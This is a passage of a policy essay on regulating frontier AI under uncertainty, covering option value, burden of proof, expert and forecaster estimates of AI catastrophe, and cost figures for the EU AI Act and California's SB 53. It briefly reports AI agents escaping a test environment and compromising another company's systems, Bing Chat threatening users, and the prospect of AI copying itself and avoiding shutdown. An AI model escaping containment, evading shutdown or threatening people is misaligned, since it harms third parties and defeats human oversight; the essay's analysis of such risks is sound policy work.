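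There is now more evidence of that kind. According to LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is no longer speculative that an agent can escape the environment its developer put it in, though these incidents don't show that AI could take over the world.

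### What waiting preserves

Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. A government that waits can still regulate, and will probably do it better, though acting early can prevent a harm that nobody could undo.

Sunstein's irreversible harm principle applies this idea to precaution. If a harm would be irreversible and regulators expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay extra now to keep the chance of preventing it, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares later. He recognises that precautions can be irreversible too. A company can't recover the money it spends complying with a rule that turns out to be pointless, and patients who die during a delay don't benefit when the government lifts it.

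A two-period example shows the trade-off between these considerations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. Without a strict rule, dangerous AI causes a loss of 1,000. The rule prevents this loss but causes a loss of 100 in each period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether AI is dangerous.

| Choice in the first period | Expected loss |
|---|---:|
| Strict rule, repealed if AI proves safe | 100 + (0.2 × 100) = 120 |
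| Strict rule that nobody can repeal | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Wait, and the evidence arrives before any harm | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Wait, and the harm arrives before the evidence | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 |

Waiting is far better if the evidence comes before the harm. Let *q* be the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the harm comes first. The expected loss from waiting is 20 + 180*q*, so adopting the repealable rule early is better only if *q* is above 56%. A permanent rule is never better than waiting in this example. But if the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the repealable rule is better than waiting once *q* exceeds about 0.5%, and even the permanent rule is better above 0.9%. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether there will be a clear warning before an irreversible harm, and the asteroid and climate examples are poor evidence about that.

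The example also assumes that evidence arrives without anyone collecting it. If no evidence arrived, a government that waited would still see a 20% chance of danger in the second period. It would then adopt the strict rule, at a cost of 100, because the expected harm without the rule would be 200. With the evidence, its expected loss is 20. A reporting or testing duty that produced the evidence would therefore be worth up to 80 units, even if it prevented no harm directly. A halt that stopped researchers from studying advanced models could eliminate this benefit, because the government might never learn that the halt was safe to lift.

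In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) base their strategy on option value. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending very large sums on the ability to regulate later, including expert staff, secure ways to share information, and powers to require reports. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They expect these preparations to cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. For example, they estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

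The case against acting too early is that rules are hard to change. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

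A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it because it would have removed options before anyone knew which ones mattered, which is also why they oppose rigid regulation. Anyone who recommends waiting because it preserves options should also oppose a law like that.

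### Permit, monitor or prohibit

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto gives a rule for when waiting makes sense. It depends on the ratio between the expected costs of two mistakes:

Cost ratio = expected cost of wrongly restricting ÷ expected cost of wrongly permitting

Each expected cost is the size of the mistake multiplied by its probability. The regulator should restrict the technology now if the ratio is very low, permit it if the ratio is very high, and wait and monitor if it is in between. The width of this middle range depends on how well the available science distinguishes dangerous technologies from safe ones.

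To see why in a simplified case, suppose a safety test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A flag is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it justifies restriction if the cost ratio is below 4. A clean result is four times as likely from a safe model, so it justifies permission if the ratio is above 1/4. It is worth waiting for the result only if the ratio is between 1/4 and 4, because the regulator would restrict the model regardless of the result below that range and permit it regardless above it.

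The case for waiting has to be made separately for each rule. With the decision table's payoffs, wrongly adopting the testing duty loses 10 units and wrongly rejecting it loses 600. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the ratio of expected losses is (0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 600), or 0.15, so the government should adopt the duty without waiting. For moving from the testing duty to licensing, the ratio is (0.9 × 490) ÷ (0.1 × 100), or about 44, so even a flag wouldn't justify licensing. Waiting for the result before deciding on licensing would make sense only if the probability of catastrophe were between about 55% and 95%.

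If the test is useless, the middle range disappears and the answer switches from restriction to permission at a ratio of 1. This is break-even analysis again, with the same missing probability. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the experts will treat the evidence as useless even when it isn't. Groups then follow their own views of the costs and polarise.

He recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a technology for a limited time, on a limited scale and under supervision. Limiting the scale reduces the harm from wrongly permitting the technology, so monitoring can become the best option even for a product that looks dangerous. This is sensible for a medical chatbot that one hospital tries for six months. It is riskier for a model that might escape, because the losses stay limited only if the containment works, and the incident at Hugging Face began with a containment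 failure.

### Who must produce the evidence

When evidence is thin, whoever bears the burden of proof tends to lose. Kaivanto quotes an extreme version of precaution under which an activity remains forbidden until science shows that the damage "will not occur". That requires complete certainty, which is more than a criminal conviction requires and more than any AI developer could provide. He also describes an extreme version of the innovation principle that permits any new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. A regulator with no access to a model could hardly ever make that case.

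Developers hold most of the evidence and may have reasons to withhold it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies about putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court. If developers may continue until the government proves a danger, they have an incentive not to look for one, or at least not to write it down.

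It helps to separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The law could require developers to test their models and hand over the results, while the government would still have to persuade a court before imposing a heavy restriction. If a developer refused to test or withheld the results, the court could assume they were unfavourable, as courts often do with documents that a party won't disclose. This would place a lighter burden on developers than drug regulation places on drug companies, which have to show that a product meets safety standards before selling it.

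Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting backed by powers to investigate.

### Rules that generate evidence

Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen others argued in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal" rules, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues object that such standards can entrench inaction. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and fossil fuel companies later used similar arguments. The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. For example, researchers can easily detect a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler biases often remain after training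 removes the insults.

They also found the 2024 proposals too vague to guide anyone. In 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group made more specific ones. Governments would encourage testing before release, with outside evaluators who disclose who paid them and how much access they had. Major developers would have to publish more about their safety practices, and authorities would track harm after release, using a database like the US one for cyber incidents. Independent researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection, since many companies' terms of service forbid the methods they need. The group also acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

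The two sides largely agree on these measures. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list fifteen measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements and reporting of adverse events, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be like.

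Companies may fear that the information will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen because the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. However, they slightly underestimate the burden on companies. Registering a model only takes paperwork, but an independent assessment can take weeks and expose trade secrets.

The distinction between process and substance is also less clear when a model's release depends on its test results. A duty to test a model and report the results mainly produces evidence if the developer may release the model anyway. If the model has to pass first, the duty is a form of licensing, and the government must justify where it sets the pass mark.

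## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep guesses about extinction out of policy. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis answer that a government can't avoid guessing, because whatever it does about AI makes sense only at some probabilities of catastrophe. Both could be partly right, since a probability inferred from a government's behaviour may be worthless as evidence of the actual risk.

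### What a choice reveals

Friedman took his view that choices reveal probabilities from the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be inferred from their bets. If a minister would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if an AI catastrophe happens, the minister's probability of a catastrophe is 20%. Phillips-Robins accepts that most people would decline such a bet, but a legislature still has to choose a policy.

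Sunstein agrees that people's choices imply probabilities, as do his dogs' choices, but he doesn't think the implied figure tells anyone how likely the event is. In his example, an urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Someone who agrees to draw is acting as if at least half the balls were blue, but knows no more about the urn than someone who refuses. Elster made the same point about Norway in the year 3000: a researcher can always extract a number, but that alone is no reason to act on it.

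For a proportionality test, Sunstein and Elster have the stronger argument, because a government has to justify a rule to the people it burdens. If the only evidence that a legislature puts the risk above 83% is its vote for licensing, it can't use that figure to defend the vote. Phillips-Robins wants officials to improve their estimates, but they need some evidence to do so.

A range of probabilities can also satisfy the Dutch book argument. Suppose the minister will buy the ticket on a catastrophe for 10 cents or less, sell one for 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Selling at 40 cents is equivalent to paying 60 cents for the opposite ticket, which is worth a dollar if there is no catastrophe. The two tickets together cost at most 70 cents and always pay a dollar, so nobody can use these trades to guarantee the minister a loss. A range from 10% to 40% is therefore as safe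 from a Dutch book as a single probability. The minister still has to choose a policy, but the same policy may be best at every probability in the range.

Sunstein expects regulators to have probability ranges most of the time. He considers pure deep uncertainty "pretty rare", at least over long periods. Food safety, workplace accidents and air pollution produce repeated cases from which officials can calculate frequencies. Elsewhere, officials can often give an upper and a lower limit. His examples include catastrophe risks of 1% to 5% and 2% to 30%. He adds that exotic cases do arise and that people are living with some now.

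A wide probability range can be more useful than a narrow one. With the invented payoffs in the decision table, the testing duty is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1.6%. An official who knew only that the probability was between 2% and 30% could therefore adopt the duty, but a range of 1% to 5% wouldn't settle the decision because it includes values on both sides of 1.6%.

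### What experts and forecasters estimate

One way to get a range is to survey AI researchers, as Katja Grace and colleagues did with 2,778 of them in 2023. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

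That survey is now three years old, and its answers depended heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues point out a gap of more than 69 years between the median date for "full automation of labor" and the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that could do the same work. Answers also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question before anyone had spoken. People who go to an evening event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most.

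*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates of 272 experts recruited in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each person covering only those in their own field. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

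These figures are so high partly because catastrophe was defined broadly. The definition included more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or damage on a civilisational scale to something like democracy. Shulman and Thornley used a cautious value of $7 million per life, which would make a million deaths equivalent to a loss of $7 trillion, or 70 times the financial threshold. Two experts could both have answered 20% even if one was thinking of a ruinous cyberattack and the other of a pandemic. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

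Saeri and colleagues give a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval measures how much the average might change with a different selection of experts, not how far the average is from the truth. The researchers describe their figures as a summary of belief.

The latest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round held in May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They did so for a world of slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for a world of rapid progress, where by 2030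 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panel members gave much higher probabilities to smaller disasters. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

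### Does discussion narrow the gap?

In April and May 2023, the same institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about extinction. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

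The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted demonstrations. The worried group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups would have learned something from a finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer to one of the best questions they could find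 for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

The two groups' estimates differ partly because of how catastrophe is defined. When the question was whether more than 60% of humans would die within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%, but that is little help to a government deciding on a testing duty this year.

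Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work by 2047, assuming this happens this century, while the median expert expected it by 2050.

### How accurate are the forecasters?

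Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, described by Hadshar, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

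The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, while the experts had given 24.6%.

This is a reason to distrust very low estimates that rest on AI advancing slowly, but a weaker reason to believe the high ones. Someone can be wrong about how quickly AI improves and still be right that killing most of humanity would remain difficult, and none of the questions resolved so far tested that second belief.

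### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers estimate the probability of a reactor accident by splitting it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results, rather than polling one another. The equivalent for AI is a threat model, which describes who does what with a system and how harm follows.

Ziosi and colleagues sketch a ransomware scenario. A moderately well-funded criminal group attacks small businesses, using AI to collect email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages. AI reduces the time and expertise needed at each step, so the group can attack more often and with a higher success rate. Suppose there were 10,000 attempts a year without AI, of which 2% succeeded at an average cost of €50,000. The yearly loss would be 10,000 × 0.02 × €50,000, or €10 million. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the loss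 would be €30 million. These figures are invented, but a regulator could check each against police reports, insurance claims and tests of what a model can do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies a similar approach to larger dangers, where the inputs are harder to find. Tests and exercises can supply some of the inputs for a biological attack. In 2024, RAND researchers had teams play terrorists planning such an attack and found that the language models of the time made little appreciable difference. That result is out of date because models have improved so much since, but the method still works, and researchers could repeat it with a current model. Doing so would help estimate how much AI helps a group that is already trying to carry out an attack, but not how many groups will try.

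There is almost no history from which to estimate the probability of losing control of AI. Suppose people have used frontier models widely for four years without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record would be 92% if the true risk were 2% a year, and 99.6% if it were 0.1% a year. The record therefore hardly helps distinguish the two risks, although one is 20 times the other. Even with a risk of 50% a year, there would be a one in sixteen chance of four years without a catastrophe.

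Ziosi and colleagues describe combining test results, usage data, incident reports and studies of how much models help attackers as an open problem. They also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may report a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or may call it "moderate". A regulator can't do a break-even analysis with a label like "moderate".

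### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks from events that have never happened. The method is meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. The paper's precedent is the US terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, officials described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction, and asked insurers what losses they would face.

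Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those known only to God. Writing scenarios brings events out of the last group, so that someone can start estimating them. Each round has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of how AI leads to a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
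3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any catastrophes that really occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The mathematics is a standard insurance model, in which catastrophes arrive at random. If λ is the average number per year and ξ is the average loss from each, then:

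Expected yearly loss = λ × ξ

For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years. An analyst who relied on history alone would therefore put the yearly loss from AI catastrophes at zero until the first one happened. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both λ and ξ. Some analysts will pick up part of the imagined risk without any formal exercise. If π is the fraction they pick up, then:

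Error from not speculating = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Carpenter and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, but they give no figures. If underwriters expected such an attack once in 200 years and put the loss at $40 billion, λ would be 0.005 and the expected yearly loss would be $200 million. An analyst who identified only 30% of the risk unaided would estimate $60 million, which is $140 million too low. The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. Most years would bring no loss and a rare year would bring $40 billion, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be about $2.8 billion, 14 times the average.

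The error formula favors the method because it treats the underwriters' estimate as the true value. If they had overestimated the frequency tenfold, the true expected loss would be $20 million, and the analyst who hadn't speculated would be closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility that underwriters panic and their estimates lead a regulator to ban a harmless technology. They propose keeping the people who write the stories separate from the underwriters who price them, so that the underwriters can treat a vivid story with suspicion. That should help, but underwriters normally learn from claims, and there are no claims for an event that has never happened.

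The Atlanta exercise is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because insurers estimated only the losses from a bomb, not how likely the bomb was. It shows that people can estimate the losses from an imagined event (ξ), but most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over its likelihood (λ).

Carpenter and colleagues concede other limits. Their model treats attacks as independent, but attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method. A misaligned AI system might choose a route that nobody had written about, so the agency might have to keep some of its stories secret. They also warn against adopting the harshest available rule merely because a story describes the end of the world.

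Scenarios may be more useful to a regulator than probability estimates. Germany's constitutional court wanted a coherent account of how a disaster would happen, and a good scenario provides one. It can also show where a fairly light measure, such as monitoring requests to a model for suspicious activity or checking laboratory supplies, would stop the chain of events. The regulator would still need evidence from tests or incidents that the steps are possible.

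### Harms that leave records

The FBI reports losses from cyber-enabled crime every year. The 2025 figure was nearly $21 billion, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of what faster progress would add to that year's losses, and the forecasts can be checked against the FBI's later reports.

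Many panel members expected AI-enabled deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. But the FBI's totals don't separate the damage AI causes from damage criminals would have done anyway. If AI caused between 10% and 50% of the FBI's $21 billion total, its share would be between $2.1 billion and $10.5 billion, a fivefold range. By comparison, in 2023 the worried group's final estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

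Incident records cover only the early steps toward loss of control. In the containment failures of mid-2026, AI agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In no recorded incident did an agent go on to sustain itself and defeat serious attempts to shut it down. Records of more containment failures would help in estimating how often they happen, and might sway sceptics who want demonstrations, but estimates for the later steps would still depend on judgment.

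### Is a range enough for the testing duty?

If a government uses the full range of estimates, it cannot settle the decision, because the sceptics' 0.12% is below the break-even figure of 1.6% and the worried group's 20% is above it. The comparison is also rough, because the payoffs in the decision table are invented and the forecasters had different catastrophes in mind.

Whether the estimated risk exceeds 1.6% also depends on the period. The median expert's 2026 estimates for 2100 are above 1.6% whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Those for 2030 are below it in both cases, and for 2050 one is above it and the other below. A government that adopts a five-year testing duty expiring in 2031 should compare the duty's costs with the risk over those five years, and shouldn't count the probability of a catastrophe in the 2080s.

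Weighting the two scenarios in the 2050 case produces a margin too thin to base a law on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. If everything else is treated as slow progress, the weighted average is 0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1%, or about 1.9%, which is just enough. But the institute later corrected its account of the 23%, because the question had asked panel members to predict how the panel would judge progress in 2030.

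A better approach is to ask how much credence the worried group deserves. Suppose a government thinks that either the worried group's 20% or the sceptics' 0.12% is right. Its overall probability exceeds 1.6% if it gives the worried group more than about an 8% chance of being right. To reject the testing duty, it would have to be more than 92% confident in the sceptics, who belong to a class of forecasters that has underestimated AI progress. Officials can make and defend this judgment more easily than an estimate of the probability of extinction, because they can examine both groups' arguments and records, although Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly object that the 8% is another number without a basis.

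The same estimates count against strict licensing, which beats the testing duty only if the probability is above about 83%. No group's estimate is close to that, and even the Harvard audience averaged only 50.5%. People whose estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of more than 160 could therefore agree that, with these payoffs, the testing duty is better than licensing.

A government that trusts the sceptics completely has one other way to justify testing: making it cheaper. At a probability of 0.12%, a duty that avoids 600 units of harm is worth adopting if it costs less than about 0.7 units instead of 10.

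## What frontier AI rules cost and what they prevent

A government can find out what a testing duty costs, and how much harm the tests avert, without settling how likely an AI catastrophe is. The amount of harm averted can reverse the decision. If the testing duty in the decision table saves 600 units in a catastrophe, it is worth adopting once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 1.6%. If the tests miss most dangerous models and the duty saves only 20 units, the break-even probability rises to 10/30, or about 33%. Even the worried forecasters of 2023, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, should then reject the duty, so they have as much reason as the sceptics to ask whether the tests work.

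Officials have assessed several AI laws, and most of their figures are for costs.

### The EU's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission compared five options, which it listed in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021):

1. a voluntary labelling scheme;
2. separate rules for particular sectors;
3. mandatory requirements for high-risk AI applications;
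4. the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other applications;
5. mandatory requirements for all AI applications.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission chose the fourth of five policy options. It expected companies and public bodies to spend between €100 million and €500 million on compliance by 2025, or up to 4–5% of what they invested in high-risk AI. Checking compliance might add another 2–5%. The Commission listed greater safety, better protection of fundamental rights, legal certainty and trust as benefits, but did not quantify them.

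The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion after meeting in December 2020. Both its opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The board complained that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content. It wanted a firm justification for the Commission's plan to ban four practices, and it asked how anyone would reliably identify high risks when AI systems are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting. It also asked whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market and how the Commission would define success.

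The board approved a revised draft in March 2021. Its one remaining complaint was that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The board raised no complaint about the benefits, although the table described them as either "not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate, or "not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would take much more data or many assumptions.

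That distinction is useful, but the Commission applied it badly by labelling both safety and fundamental rights "not quantifiable". There is no agreed monetary value for a privacy violation, but officials can count injuries, and US agencies routinely put a value on preventing deaths. The Commission had no figure for safety mostly because it lacked data.

### Who pays for quality management?

The largest dispute about the Act's costs was over whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it in his estimate. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already had such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes them as saying that including the cost would be "misleading".

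Researchers at CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's supporting study, estimated the cost for a company starting from nothing. The table compares their figures with those in the Commission's draft.

| Item | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Meeting the requirements, once per application | European Commission | €6,000–7,000 |
| Meeting the requirements, recurring, per application | European Commission | €5,000–8,000 |
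| Verifying compliance, per application | European Commission | €3,000–7,500 |
| Setting up a quality management system | CEPS | €193,000–330,000 |
| Maintaining the system, per year | CEPS | €71,400 |

At the top of each cost range, a company that already has a quality system pays €22,500 for its first application, including one round of recurring costs. A company without a quality system pays about €424,000, nearly 19 times as much. The Center for Data Innovation's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business is therefore close to the worst case calculated from CEPS's numbers. CEPS objected that few companies would pay the full amount and that later products could use the same quality system.

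The Commission could have turned these figures into a break-even analysis. For example, if each job applicant wrongly rejected by screening software loses €2,250, a company with a quality system would need to prevent ten such rejections for the rules to be worth their cost, and a company without one would need to prevent nearly 190. An official who didn't know how often such software discriminates could still ask whether each number was plausible for a product used by a large employer.

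An assessment has to measure costs and benefits against the same baseline. If most companies already have a quality system, the Commission is right to leave out its cost, but it can't then credit the Act with preventing harm that those systems already prevent.

The Act's cost also depends on the share of AI applications that count as high risk, which the Commission expected to be 5–15%. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, thought the definition was too broad for such a low share and asked the Parliament for a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). If the true share were 30% instead of 10%, the top estimate of €500 million would rise to about €1.5 billion. The higher cost alone wouldn't make the Act a bad bargain, since it would also protect people from three times as many systems, but it would be a worse bargain if the additional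 systems were mostly harmless.

CEPS and its partners put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, while the Commission's two percentages add up to at most 10%. The scrutiny board told the Commission to explain where and why it had departed from the CEPS study.

### Rules the 2021 figures don't cover

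None of the Commission's five options was specifically about general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added duties for those models later, while negotiating the law. A cost per application is a poor measure of costs for a frontier developer, which may train one model that thousands of other companies build into their products. The 2021 figures also don't show what a developer would spend on testing for dangerous capabilities, or what harm the testing would prevent.

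A company could not overturn the duties on this ground alone. As the firearms case showed, the EU legislature can act without an impact assessment if it has enough other information. But a government that wants to know whether the duties are worth keeping will need other evidence.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses* lists a delay to the rules for high-risk systems and the end of companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The accompanying analysis is titled a staff working document, not an impact assessment.

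Researchers at the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. Their paper *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written during the final stage of negotiations on the AI changes, warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. Some of the amendments might even increase legal uncertainty.

Their complaint about one-sided figures follows from how the Commission originally assessed the Act. If a protection is assigned no value when the legislature adopts it, removing or delaying it registers as no loss, and a year's delay to the high-risk rules looks like a pure saving. A break-even figure would at least show legislators how much harm the rules would have to prevent in that year to make the delay a mistake.

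### What California and New York counted

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must:

- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
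- publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it;
- send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't set safety standards that a model has to meet.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis, *SB 53* (2025), covers costs to the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, and the committee noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. The committee did not estimate what developers would spend or what harm the bill would prevent.

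The committee was also looking at an earlier version of the bill, which required outside audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators later dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation and moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. The last Senate analysis repeated the old fiscal estimate. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) explains that the emergency office's costs were left out because of late amendments. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget included $618,000 for that office and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice.

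The state's costs total about $2.8 million a year. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To repay the state's costs, the law has to lower the yearly probability of a $1 billion event by about 0.28 percentage points. Every $10 million a year that developers spend raises the required reduction by one percentage point.

Experts give fairly high probabilities for disasters of this size. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, or about 4% a year. At $7 million per life, 50 deaths are a loss of $350 million. Counting only the deaths avoided, SB 53 would have to prevent about a fifth of such events to cover the state's costs, or a smaller share if the typical event is larger. It is harder to judge whether a disclosure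 law can prevent that many than to judge how likely the events are.

The law's supporters argued that it requires little of large developers beyond what they already do voluntarily. If so, it adds little to their costs but also changes little about what they do. Its main benefits would be to stop companies from abandoning their promises when competition gets harder, and to make them disclose information they would otherwise withhold. The lower penalty weakens the first benefit. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a company might rather pay it once than delay an important model.

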